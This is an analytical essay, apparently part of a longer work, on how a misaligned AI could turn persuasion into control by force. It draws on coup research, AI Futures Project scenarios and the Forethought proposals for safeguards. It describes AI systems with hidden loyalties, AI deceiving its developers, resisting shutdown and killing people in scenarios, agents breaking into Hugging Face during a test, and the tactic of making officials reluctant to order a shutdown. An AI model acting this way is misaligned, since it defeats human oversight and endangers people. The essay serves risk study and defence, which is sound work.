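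Competing AI persuaders could quickly offset a misaligned AI's influence. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) expects every actor in elections and referendums to use AI persuasion soon, so that access is roughly equal and the result depends on how each side uses it. He is describing human campaigns, but a misaligned AI would face the same competition. The experiments tested one persuader without an opponent. In a real campaign, a voter whom one chatbot moved four points might talk to another that moved her back, and an official whose assistant accused a colleague could ask a rival company's assistant to examine the evidence. Rivals would not need the largest models. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a small, freely downloadable model became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one after special training.

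Rivalry helps much less if the competitors depend on the same supplier. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides use the best systems, power could pass to the companies that build them, because those companies decide which positions their models will argue for. A misaligned model that both sides used could have a similar advantage without its developer's knowledge. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), every chatbot argued its assigned position in every conversation. A misaligned model could also accept every assignment but argue one side slightly worse. A campaign could detect this by comparing models from different developers, unless those models had the same fault.

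## Police and armies that no longer need persuaded people

A misaligned AI that had won over a president would still depend on the people who carry out the president's orders. A colonel told to close parliament can refuse, and so can his soldiers. Hume's sultan depended on his guards in the same way. This dependence would shrink, and might disappear, if machines did the enforcers' work.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out this argument in detail. It concerns people who use AI to seize power rather than AI systems that seize it for themselves. Like Sharp, the report starts from every ruler's dependence on soldiers, officials and workers. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace all of them, and strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their effect. In Filan's interview, Davidson says that with powerful enough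 AI, a regime like that of the Ghanaian officers might be able to replace the people who stopped cooperating.

The argument depends on AI becoming far more capable than it is today, able to outdo top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking and to run robots that fully replace soldiers. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. At that price, a robot would cost less than a soldier almost anywhere, but robots need much more technical progress before they can match people at every task.

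### Three ways to do without supporters

A head of state could openly insist that military AI obey him personally. He could argue that he is the commander-in-chief, as heads of state usually are, and that weapons have never checked whether an order is lawful. Davidson thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the army, but its text doesn't provide for an army of robots, so he isn't confident that it would rule one out. The report describes a hypothetical system trained to follow both the law and the head of state, whose makers don't say clearly which comes first. With a rival power arming, few people would want to delay the system to settle that question.

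The same could happen in government offices. Officials who dislike an order can leak it, delay it or carry it out half-heartedly, whereas an AI system that replaces them may carry it out in full. Governments also have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use all of these powers and target them at his opponents.

AI systems might also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the army that bought them while working for someone else. The report considers the heads of AI companies the people most likely to benefit. Researchers have already demonstrated AI systems that conceal their aims, but the report describes this deception as basic and easy to discover. Nobody knows whether testers could still detect it in much more advanced systems. Detection methods will improve too, but auditors may have weaker AI than the company they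 are checking, or too little access to its work.

Even if no army had bought robots, a small group could also gain an advantage by having much better AI than everyone else for planning, persuasion or hacking. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they will probably never release some dangerous abilities to the public. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a list of proposals from 2026, notes that an executive order now gives parts of the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. That lead is short, but it would matter more if AI began to speed up AI research.

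This process can start with ordinary popularity. In one of the 2025 report's invented scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to put his directives first, with only minimal legal checks. The press protests and officials resign, but he goes ahead and the courts allow it. He has turned the influence he won by persuasion into control by choosing what the government buys. Hitler had to satisfy his generals until the summer of 1934, but a leader with automated forces would have far fewer generals to satisfy.

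### How many refusals would stop an order

In an invented example, a government orders its 120,000 police and soldiers to clear protesters from the streets of every city at once, which takes at least 100,000 people. If 20,001 of them refuse, or about one in six, only 99,999 are left and the order fails.

Now suppose that machines do most of the work and the order needs only 5,000 people. If the government still employs all 120,000 and any of them can do the job, blocking the order would take 115,001 refusals, or about 96 per cent of them. If it has dismissed all but a trained crew of 6,000, then 1,001 refusals are enough, which is one in six again.

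Automation doesn't change the share of people who must refuse for an order to fail, but it lets the ruler choose a smaller crew much more carefully. Suppose a third of the 120,000 would refuse. Before automation, the remaining 80,000 are too few to carry out the order. A crew of 6,000 drawn at random would also fail, because 2,000 would refuse. But if the ruler can tell who is willing, he can fill all 6,000 places from the 80,000, and nobody will refuse. Rulers who fear coups already promote officers for loyalty, and this is much easier with 6,000 people than with 100,000.

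The answer changes if three independent suppliers each provide a third of the machines. If one supplier's machines stand idle, because the company has withdrawn them or because they refuse unlawful orders, the ruler has to find about 32,000 people to do their work.

| | Refusals needed if all machines work | Refusals needed if one supplier's machines stand idle |
|---|---|---|
| No machines, 120,000 people | 20,001 | does not apply |
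| Machines, 120,000 people kept on | 115,001 | about 83,000 |
| Machines, crew of 6,000 | 1,001 | none, because the order fails anyway |

Having several suppliers therefore gives the most protection after the army has shrunk, when the ruler has nobody else to call on. He could weaken that protection by buying spare machines. If each of three suppliers provided enough machines for half the work, any two could do it all, so stopping the order would take refusals from two suppliers rather than one.

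A coup may need far less force than clearing every city. Davidson told Filan that it would be enough for 10 per cent of military AI systems to be secretly loyal to a plotter if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a crisis. His reasoning follows Singh's account of coups, in which most soldiers join whoever seems to be winning. On this view, if three suppliers each provided a third of the systems, one compromised supplier would be more than enough, so having several suppliers could increase the danger. If each supplier has an independent 10 per cent chance of selling machines with a hidden loyalty, the risk with a single supplier is 10 per cent. With three, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent, while the chance that two or more are is only 2.8 per cent. Three suppliers are therefore safer only if the uncompromised machines would resist the others, or if a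 third of the force is too little for a coup to succeed.

### Armies of riflemen

Some writers think automation threatens democracy itself, not only its protection against coups. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, starts from a common explanation of why democracies have dominated only in recent centuries. A medieval knight in his castle could reliably put down a peasant revolt. Guns shifted the advantage to large numbers of ordinary people, such as the mass army that France raised after its revolution, and states came to depend on ordinary people's willingness to fight. The essay suggests that a state with smart weapons may no longer need to be popular to be strong.

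Davidson makes a similar argument about the economy. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that industrialisation helped democracy emerge because an educated, free population made a country more competitive. He expects AI to reverse this.

The historical link between mass armies and democracy is weaker than it looks. One commenter on the essay notes that archers, pikemen and guns were decisively beating mounted knights by about 1500, long before most of Europe had democracy. Another argues that Athens depended on well-trained heavy infantry, who made up its voting public, rather than on a mass of interchangeable soldiers. The essay itself gives other explanations for the success of democracies, including that they can raise higher taxes and that a movement strong enough to win a civil war can usually win an election instead. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also put millions of riflemen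 into the field, so a mass army doesn't guarantee a democracy. The example of the refusals rests only on the more modest claim that a ruler who depends on many armed people has to keep most of them willing.

The essay's readers also disagreed about whether robots could hold a country. One commenter argued that the hard part of an occupation is convincing people that the government is legitimate, because otherwise a ruler gets little out of a modern economy and rebels can keep him away from most of its resources. Another replied that a ruler whose robots do the work needs mines and factories more than he needs people. The first commenter answered that no practical number of robots could protect mines from a hostile population unless their owner was willing to kill or expel it. They disagree more about how much killing a ruler would accept than about robots. Human soldiers sometimes limit the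 killing by refusing to shoot, but a misaligned AI with its own machines might not face that limit.

### What machines did by late 2026

Armies and intelligence services keep much of this work secret, but the available information suggests that by late 2026 software was doing a good deal of the work of finding and choosing targets, and much less of the work of using force. According to Forethought, the US military reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, though soldiers carried out the raid. Forethought also reports that Claude helped with targeting during the fighting with Iran.

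In Ukraine, drones cause most of the casualties at the front, but people still fly most of them, in some cases with software that steers the last stretch. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). The paper adds that people linked to the cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to get drone training. It concludes that human skill has spread from conflict zones so far, but knowledge of AI has not.

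Police forces have automated less. London's Metropolitan Police scan crowds with live facial recognition, but officers decide whether to stop someone the software has matched. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives carried by a robot that an officer controlled remotely.

Surveillance is the easiest part of police work to automate because it consists mostly of handling information. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 staff and at least 170,000 informants to watch 16 million people. Software that reads messages and matches faces could do much of their work. But surveillance achieves little without enforcers who will act on it. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the police and soldiers waiting for them did not attack. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

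### Slow procurement, upkeep and human authorisation

Armies buy weapons slowly and test them for years. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced a programme called Replicator, which was meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It reportedly delivered hundreds. The Forethought report acknowledges that armies will be cautious but predicts that competition between them will make them less so. Replicator's results support doubts about that prediction for now, though it was a peacetime programme. Ukraine, fighting for its survival, went from a few drones to millions in about three years.

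Weak states may be the least cautious about handing work to AI. Kempkey and her co-authors consider fragile states in long wars, which lose the people and money they need to run a government. AI may seem an attractive way to fill the gaps in administration, intelligence and decision-making. Each job would pass to a machine because nobody else was left to do it, without any leader having to plan a seizure of power. If the system were misaligned, it would gain information and authority where few people could check it, and perhaps nobody would have both the right and the means to shut it down. There were 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

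Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper and give reasons to doubt it. A government at war may prefer a reliable system to a powerful but unpredictable one, because a failure could be disastrous. Officials may keep the power to override the AI, which might improve record-keeping and reduce corruption. The argument also applies only if such states get hold of highly capable AI. It is therefore best treated as a question for research, but it concerns places that discussions of American or Chinese robots usually leave out.

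Machines also need people to charge them, repair them, load their weapons and keep their networks running, and any of these people can refuse. Refusals by strikers and officials defeated Kapp's coup in Berlin, but they take time to work. A drone with a full battery can clear a square before its mechanics have heard about the order, and a mechanic who never sees the square may find it easier to keep working than a soldier who is told to shoot. The need for upkeep is therefore a better safeguard against a long occupation than against a sudden coup. This safeguard would disappear only if robots repaired other robots, which the report assumes but present machines can't do.

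Another safeguard is that humans still authorise force. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, requires systems that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. According to the Forethought proposals, only this directive governs such weapons in the United States, and the government could withdraw it at any time. The directive also doesn't require a separate person for each weapon. One officer could authorise an attack by 500 machines, leaving one person able to refuse where there might once have been 500. Human authorisation therefore protects people only if each person who gives it controls a small enough part of the force.

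### What carries over to a misaligned AI

Davidson and his co-authors say their argument doesn't depend on whether developers succeed in making AI do what they intend. If they succeed, a leader can use obedient systems to seize power. If they fail without noticing, he may attempt a coup with systems that are deceiving him, and it may well work for a while, until the systems take power themselves. In the interview Davidson describes a president who believes his military AI is loyal to him. If it isn't, his coup lays the groundwork for a takeover by AI.

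Machines that belong to a misaligned AI would be no more likely to refuse its orders than a dictator's machines would be to refuse his. Testers would also have about as much trouble finding hidden aims that arose by accident in training as finding ones that a person planted. A system skilled at hacking might also take over machines without persuading anyone to hand them over, so it would need no human allies. This became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' abilities. Kempkey and colleagues list the incident among recent losses of control.

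Other parts do not carry over. A human plotter has to want power and trust the machines enough to use them, so he is unlikely to use an obviously misaligned system. But a misaligned AI does not need a plotter if an honest government has already put it in charge of weapons. Better alignment would protect against such an AI but not against a president with a perfectly obedient robot army, and it would even make him safer from his own machines.

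The comparison also suggests how an AI could protect itself from its human allies, a question premise 4 left open. A ruler who replaces his soldiers with machines removes the people who could have overruled the machines. Egypt's sultans relied on mamluks partly because these slave soldiers had no ties to the population, and in 1250 the mamluks killed their sultan and took the throne. An AI in the mamluks' position would need to persuade only the ruler, and it could stop once his human soldiers were gone.

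### Keeping a power to refuse

When President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea in 2024, several commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse, according to the Forethought proposals. The proposals aim to preserve this kind of check when fewer humans are left to provide it. They include limits on how much autonomous force one person may command, a requirement that several people approve an order, and technical restrictions on where a weapon can operate. Congress could add such rules to the defence and intelligence bills it has to pass every year. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has also drawn Congress's attention to autonomous weapons and surveillance.

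To enforce the rules, the proposals would have governments log how they use AI, automatically report suspicious behaviour to courts or congressional committees, and let whistleblowers in secret services speak to Congress. Companies can't easily do this, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Machines may be easier to audit than officials, since they leave records that other machines can search. A leader could still abolish the logs, but only openly, which might warn people.

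Buying from several suppliers helps only if they are independent. The Forethought report warns that three manufacturers may all use one company's AI to design and run their weapons, so a single hidden loyalty or security flaw would affect them all. If one company gets far ahead, an army may also have no second supplier worth using. The report therefore recommends that governments use several AI developers as well as several manufacturers, and avoid merging development into a single national project unless other risks require it.

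Developers could also train military AI to refuse unlawful orders. This would be the most direct replacement for a soldier's conscience, but the AI would have to apply the law correctly. South Korea's constitution allows the president to declare martial law in an emergency and obliges him to lift it if the National Assembly demands this. When Yoon declared it, an order to send troops to the Assembly building might have looked lawful, though an order to drag out deputies before they could vote would have been easier to recognise as unlawful. An AI would have had minutes to decide whether to obey, while the Constitutional Court took four months to rule against Yoon and remove him.

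A leader who already controls the courts can decide what counts as lawful. Venezuela's supreme court certified Maduro's victory in August 2024, so police robots that accepted its rulings would have treated him as the rightful president and the protesters as rebels. Developers could instead train machines to reach their own view of the law, but people may not trust machines to do that. A misaligned system might use its discretion against lawful orders, including an order to shut down. The report also considers having AI follow the rulings of a special committee, but rejects complete deference. At present an army would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed all power for itself, but a committee that every machine obeyed could stage a coup.

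Two of the report's suggestions don't depend on the machine's judgment. One is a remote off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation, although whoever holds it could also turn off units defending parliament. The other is to ban fully autonomous weapons from acting against a country's own citizens and leave any domestic uprising to human forces. The ban would do little to limit their use in a war with a foreign power, which is the usual reason given for building them. It could fail if a leader ignored it in a crisis or adapted general-purpose robots that it didn't cover. While the ban held, the government in the invented example would again need 100,000 willing people to clear the streets, and 20,001 refusals would stop it.

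## How fast an AI and its allies could make their position hold by force

A ruler with enough machines could do without willing soldiers, but somebody has to build and deliver the machines first. Premise 4 includes the claim that a misaligned AI might convert influence into control faster than human politicians do. Hitler received the army's personal oath 549 days after becoming chancellor, and elected leaders who dismantle democracy by law have typically taken several years. AI systems do many kinds of work far faster than people, but dividing those times by the difference in speed would give the wrong answer, because some of the time is spent waiting for dates and deliveries that faster thinking doesn't bring forward.

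### Planning, calendars and equipment

The time a conversion takes has three parts. One part, W, is the time spent on planning and coordination, which includes drafting laws, finding out who will cooperate and winning those people over. An AI could shorten W a great deal, since it can draft a bill in minutes and talk to a thousand officials at once. Let s be the factor by which it speeds up this work. s is limited because the officials still have to read the bill and discuss it with each other.

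C is the time spent waiting on legal and electoral calendars. Elections and sittings of parliament have set dates that only the officials in charge can bring forward. After Nayib Bukele's party won El Salvador's election, it had to wait two months before the new assembly could dismiss the constitutional judges. The party's deputies then saved time by skipping the hearing.

P is the time needed to build equipment and get it into use. The whole conversion takes

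T = W/s + C + P

T is the quantity that the earlier inequality, N + A < C, called C. In this formula C covers only the calendars.

The same limit affects scientific work in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In September 2027 an invented company runs 300,000 copies of an AI system, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, which is equal to the labour of 15 million researchers. Its research goes only about 50 times faster, because the company lacks the computing power to run all the experiments they propose. In 2028 new medicines arrive every week, but approval by the US drug regulator still delays them.

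### The 549 days with a faster planner

Nobody knows how much of Hitler's 549 days went into planning, so the split here is invented. Suppose planning took 40 per cent, or about 220 days, and calendars and equipment took the other 329. If an AI planned ten times faster, planning would take 22 days, and T would be 22 + 329 = 351 days. This example illustrates how the parts add up and does not estimate how long a real takeover would last. The table shows T in days for different values of planning's share and the AI's speed.

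| Planning's share of the 549 days | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 50 | Planning takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 494 | 450 | 441 | 439 |
| 40% | 439 | 351 | 334 | 329 |
| 60% | 384 | 253 | 226 | 220 |
| 80% | 329 | 154 | 119 | 110 |

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a process can save no more time than that part takes. If planning takes 40 per cent of the total time, making the planner 50 times faster instead of ten saves less than three more weeks. If planning took 60 per cent, a planner ten times faster would complete the whole process more than three months sooner than it would at 40 per cent. To judge how quickly an AI could turn influence into control, it is therefore more useful to know what steps are involved than how clever the AI is.

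The German case may make securing a position by force look easier than it would be for an AI. The Nazis already had a private force larger than the army, so they had little left to build, and P was small. Their last step came when President Hindenburg died, at a time no one had planned. An AI without a movement of its own might face a much larger P.

The formula also adds the three parts as if each began when the one before it ended. They can overlap, and an AI that keeps track of many tasks at once might overlap them more than people do. Suppose calendars and equipment each took half of the 329 days, and the factories could run during the other two parts. The equipment would be ready before the planning and the calendars were over, so the total would be 22 + 165 = 187 days. Overlapping the work would save almost as many days as the tenfold speed-up did.

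How fast an AI and its allies could secure their position by force depends on how many machines they need and how quickly factories can multiply. AI Futures Project estimates that an economy of robots building robots, with a superhuman AI in charge, would at first double in about a year, whereas the human economy doubles in about twenty. A government with 10,000 robots that needs 100,000 to clear the streets would have to double its stock 3.3 times, which would take more than three years at that rate. If the doubling time fell to ten weeks, as the group thinks it eventually might, the government would need about 33 weeks.

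P could also be close to zero. If an army has already bought autonomous weapons for ordinary defence, perhaps years before anyone thought of misusing them, a plotter who gains control of their software has nothing left to build. A government that automates its forces should therefore expect later attempts to take control by force to be faster, whether people or AI systems make them.

### What defenders are waiting for

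A conversion that takes 351 days is only dangerous if nobody stops it in that time. People might stop it at the next election or after discovering it, and rival AI systems might become strong enough to interfere.

An election helps least against someone who starts right after one. A four-year term has 1,461 days, so either the 549-day or the 351-day version would fit within it. Faster conversion matters more to someone who can't choose when to start. If elections are held every two years, as for the US House of Representatives, and the start falls on a random day, the chance of an election before the end is 549/730, or 75 per cent, for the 549-day version. It is 48 per cent for the 351-day version and 21 per cent for the 154 days in the table's last row. The election can help only if voters know by then that something is wrong.

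Nobody has measured how long people take to notice an AI that is quietly gaining influence. Computer break-ins give some idea, though they are easier to notice. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident (2026) covers an attack that ran from 11 to 13 July. By 20 July, the company had worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. The victim of that attack complained, but an official who receives slanted advice may never learn that it was slanted.

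The scenarios assume how long rivals would need to catch up. AI Futures Project has used leads of one month, two to three months and three to six months in different stories. With s = 10, the conversion fits into six months only if planning made up at least 75 per cent of the 549 days, and into three months only if it made up at least 93 per cent. It can't fit into one month, because it would take 55 days even if it were all planning.

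These comparisons favour the defenders, but a rival that catches up won't necessarily stop the leader. The rival's AI may also be misaligned and prefer a bargain to a fight, or a government may hand the rival's computers to the leader. Both happen in the scenarios.

### Three scenarios and their dates

A scenario is an argument, not evidence. It describes one sequence of events that its writers find plausible under certain assumptions, and the dates follow from those assumptions. All three scenarios come from the AI Futures Project and use a similar calendar for AI progress, so their agreement doesn't count as three separate opinions. The group compares guessing the strategy of a system more capable than any human to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

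AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is about a person who uses AI to gain power. It rests on four assumptions:

1. Developers can give AI systems the goals they intend.
2. Nobody can reliably check which goals a system has, so nobody catches the plot.
3. One company is well ahead, here by three to six months.
4. Its chief wants power and takes the chance when it comes.

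The group admits that the first two are in tension, because it is hard to see how developers could be sure of giving a system the right goals if they can't tell what goals it has. It also says many safety researchers doubt the first.

In the story, the chief of the fictional company OpenBrain secretly has its AI systems made loyal to himself in August 2027. Later that year the US government sets up a committee to oversee the company, and he loses his special access, but the AI is already loyal to him and talks the committee's more ambitious members out of taking more control. Early in 2028 the President merges the rival American projects into OpenBrain. The armed forces adopt the AI late that year, while it quietly improves the chief's public image and hinders his rivals. A politician close to him wins the presidential election and appoints him a special adviser. He then replaces the other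 advisers with his own people, until he actually governs in the president's place, as a shogun did under a Japanese emperor.

About seventeen months pass between the secret change in August 2027 and the new president's inauguration in January 2029, nearly as long as Hitler took. The AI in this story is far better than any person at politics and needs almost no time to plan, but it spends most of this period waiting for the election and inauguration. The group dates the decisive change to August 2027, when the chief reaches what it calls "an essentially winning position". Anyone trying to stop him may therefore have had only a few weeks to do so.

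AI Futures Project also remarks that a company chief gaining power with a loyal AI would look basically identical, from the outside, to one whose AI is using him and will later turn on him. The chief can't inspect the AI's goals either, so he would need unreasonable confidence to go ahead, and the group hopes this might deter him. Some measures would help against both dangers, such as making companies show governments what their most capable systems are doing. The group thinks a sufficiently worried government could prevent a chief from seizing power with a loyal AI, and could do so much more easily than it could prevent misalignment.

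The team members guess there is a 2 to 20 per cent chance that a company chief uses AI to become dictator, if no AI takes over first.

In the takeover ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI has goals of its own. Researchers find signs of this in autumn 2027, and the press reports them. The oversight committee votes six to four to keep using the system, partly because a Chinese company is only two months behind. A successor comes into use in November, and by December it is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. At that point it could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it keeps working through the existing government. The AI Futures Project says December was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

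The force comes much later. In 2028 the armed forces put the AI into their weapons programmes, and special economic zones build robots, reaching a million a month by the end of the year. The AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030, two and a half years after it could have tried a coup. It waits because people trust it more the longer it goes without betraying them, and it needs them less as more factories are built.

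In this ending, people lose control before any machine has replaced a soldier, because the officials who could stop the AI don't want to. They could still change their minds in 2028, but the group assumes they don't. It also says the story would make sense if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The officials already want to beat China, so the AI only has to agree with them. The speed therefore comes largely from a race that people started, and it would be less plausible in a calmer year.

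AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the scenario by giving OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind it and having OpenBrain's misaligned AI resist being shut down. In September 2027, OpenBrain researchers collect evidence against the AI. A whistleblower passes their memo to a newspaper on 10 October, and the President orders a shutdown later that month. Copies of the AI survive abroad, and in November it offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, begin to use it, and some give it control of weapons.

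The AI has won the support of a dozen governments in about three weeks. But it and its ally, a misaligned Chinese system, estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over. If they wait to gather more weapons, the American rival's AI will overtake them, because the United States has far more computing power. In December they give up the attempt and bargain for a share of outer space instead. A new jointly designed AI is to enforce the bargain, and making the special chips for it takes nearly a year.

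| | Company chief | *AI 2027*, takeover ending | Competing AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over the nearest rival | 3 to 6 months | 2 to 3 months | 1 month |
| Time to win over the people who matter | about 17 months | about 3 months | about 3 weeks |
| Force | in reserve, never used | used in mid-2030 | not enough to win |
| Slowest part | the 2028 election | building robots | building weapons, then chips |

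In all three scenarios, the AI wins people over faster than it can do everything else. This may be wrong, but it doesn't follow just from assuming that AI will be very capable, since the scenarios could have included equally fast factories.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finds the story of the competing AIs "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he says such things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. The story's author thinks the bargain could also plausibly collapse and a world war follow, and chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to work out. The group says that when it published *AI 2027*, 2027 was the single year it thought most likely for superhuman AI, not its median forecast, and that events could unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035.

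### Whether an AI would need force at all

People who study these risks disagree about whether an AI that is very good at persuasion would have to convert its influence into another kind of power. Some argue that it would if several companies were within months of each other, because equally capable systems with other goals would appear while it was still slowly shifting public opinion. It would need a faster second step, and persuasion would mainly help by getting its own company and government to go along. Making itself much smarter may not be an option, because it would face the same problem as its developers in ensuring that a smarter successor shares its goals.

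*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* avoids this difficulty because its AI has no close rival and can take its time. But in early 2026, when the AI Futures Project wrote its scenario of competing AIs, it saw a few companies vying for the lead and expected this to continue through 2027.

Alex Kastner, the mathematician who wrote the company-chief scenario, came to the opposite view. An earlier version of his story included a military coup, which he dropped because an AI able to control robots well enough to defeat the human military could probably also win by less heavy-handed means. He also writes in the scenario that a coup would bring turmoil and resistance even with a superhuman AI in charge.

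A sceptic can reply that gentle persuasion is too weak. Suppose a company chief has one chance in a thousand of becoming the country's real ruler without secret help. If his AI improves the odds tenfold by slanting the news a little in his favour and hampering his opponents, his chance rises to about 1 per cent. To reach an even chance, he would need the odds to improve about a thousandfold, and help on that scale would be hard to hide from the people who were losing. Kastner thinks that an AI no better at politics than the best humans might already have a good chance of success if it knew what every important person wanted and could influence all of them in a coordinated way. He also stresses that the chief starts with power and prestige. Such a person might begin with one chance in fifty, which a tenfold improvement in the odds would raise to about 17 per cent.

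The story is weaker evidence for rule by persuasion alone than it first appears, because Kastner's chief has an AI with hidden control over the Pentagon's autonomous weapons. He never uses them, but he could if his followers deserted him. In Machiavelli's terms, he is an armed prophet whose followers happen not to lose faith. By the definition used here, he has also converted his influence into control, since that control no longer depends on people staying convinced.

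For persuasion alone to be enough, an AI would have to keep people convinced indefinitely. N, the time they need to notice a mistake, would then be unlimited, so it wouldn't matter how long the AI took to turn influence into control. The persuasion experiments tested only single conversations, so they don't show whether this is possible.

In a comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a reader says that control of resources passes from companies to AIs when enough military power obeys the AI to stop others from taking those resources. This suggests a test for when an AI's position is secure. By this test, the AI in the takeover ending of *AI 2027* isn't secure in December 2027, however many officials trust it, and it probably becomes secure only during the build-up of robots. People would have had a year or more to withdraw their trust, if something had prompted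 them to.

### How success could expose the AI

The more influence an AI gains, the more people have a reason to investigate it. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a friend's view that there is something like an efficient market for power, in which others copy or block any easy way to gain power as soon as somebody finds it. The essay responds that Lenin and Hitler succeeded anyway, and that an AI could wait years for its chance, as Lenin did.

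This reply works better against the claim that a takeover is impossible than against the claim that it would be slow, because an AI whose rivals are three months behind can't spend years waiting for a war. The author expects the spread of AI to cause crises by itself, for instance through unemployment, which could shorten the wait. The author also believes there are much quicker ways to power than through human allies, and discusses allies only to show that the slow way would be enough.

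In *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an AI that tried to win over the leading people at its own company would need to persuade nearly all of them at about the same time, or the company would split. Even if it succeeded, alarmed outsiders could shut it down through a new law, public revolt or action by a hostile state. The AI in the essay therefore seeks broad public support first, so that a shutdown would be unpopular. According to the essay, people watch for open threats and are less alert to gradual changes in what everyone believes.

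After the Hugging Face incident, a comment on *Toddler Shoggoth Has Plenty Of Raw Material*, a later copy of the essay, argued that the chance of being shut down is the main thing deterring a rational AI. People are likely to detect a long plan even if every step is covert, so the comment concluded that deterrence depends mostly on how likely they are to shut the AI down once they detect it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed each month. Over 18 months, the time Hitler took to turn influence into control, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60 per cent. Over 12 months it is 46 per cent. The chance of a shutdown also depends on how likely officials are to act once they know.

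| | Officials act 90% of the time | Officials act 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 54% | 12% |
| 12 months | 41% | 9% |

An AI lowers its risk of being shut down much more by making officials reluctant to order a shutdown than by finishing six months sooner. If these proportions are even roughly right, defenders should worry less about how fast an AI can plan and more about whether people would act on bad news about a system they depend on.

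The scenarios differ on whether public anger gets the AI shut down. In the story of the competing AIs, four patients die in mid-2027 after an AI removes a safety check from hospital software. Protests follow, and Congress passes a law. When the memo about OpenBrain's AI leaks a few months later, the President orders its shutdown within three weeks. One reader of that scenario thinks this is far too hopeful and expects the deaths to stay in the news for only a day. In *AI 2027*, the public is just as angry about the leaked evidence and Congress issues subpoenas, but nobody stops the system.

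In *AI 2027*, officials agree in August 2027 on an emergency system for shutting down any data centre where something suspicious happens. The system needs no persuasion to work, but someone has to decide to use it, and by the end of the year the most powerful people who could make that decision are asking the AI for advice.
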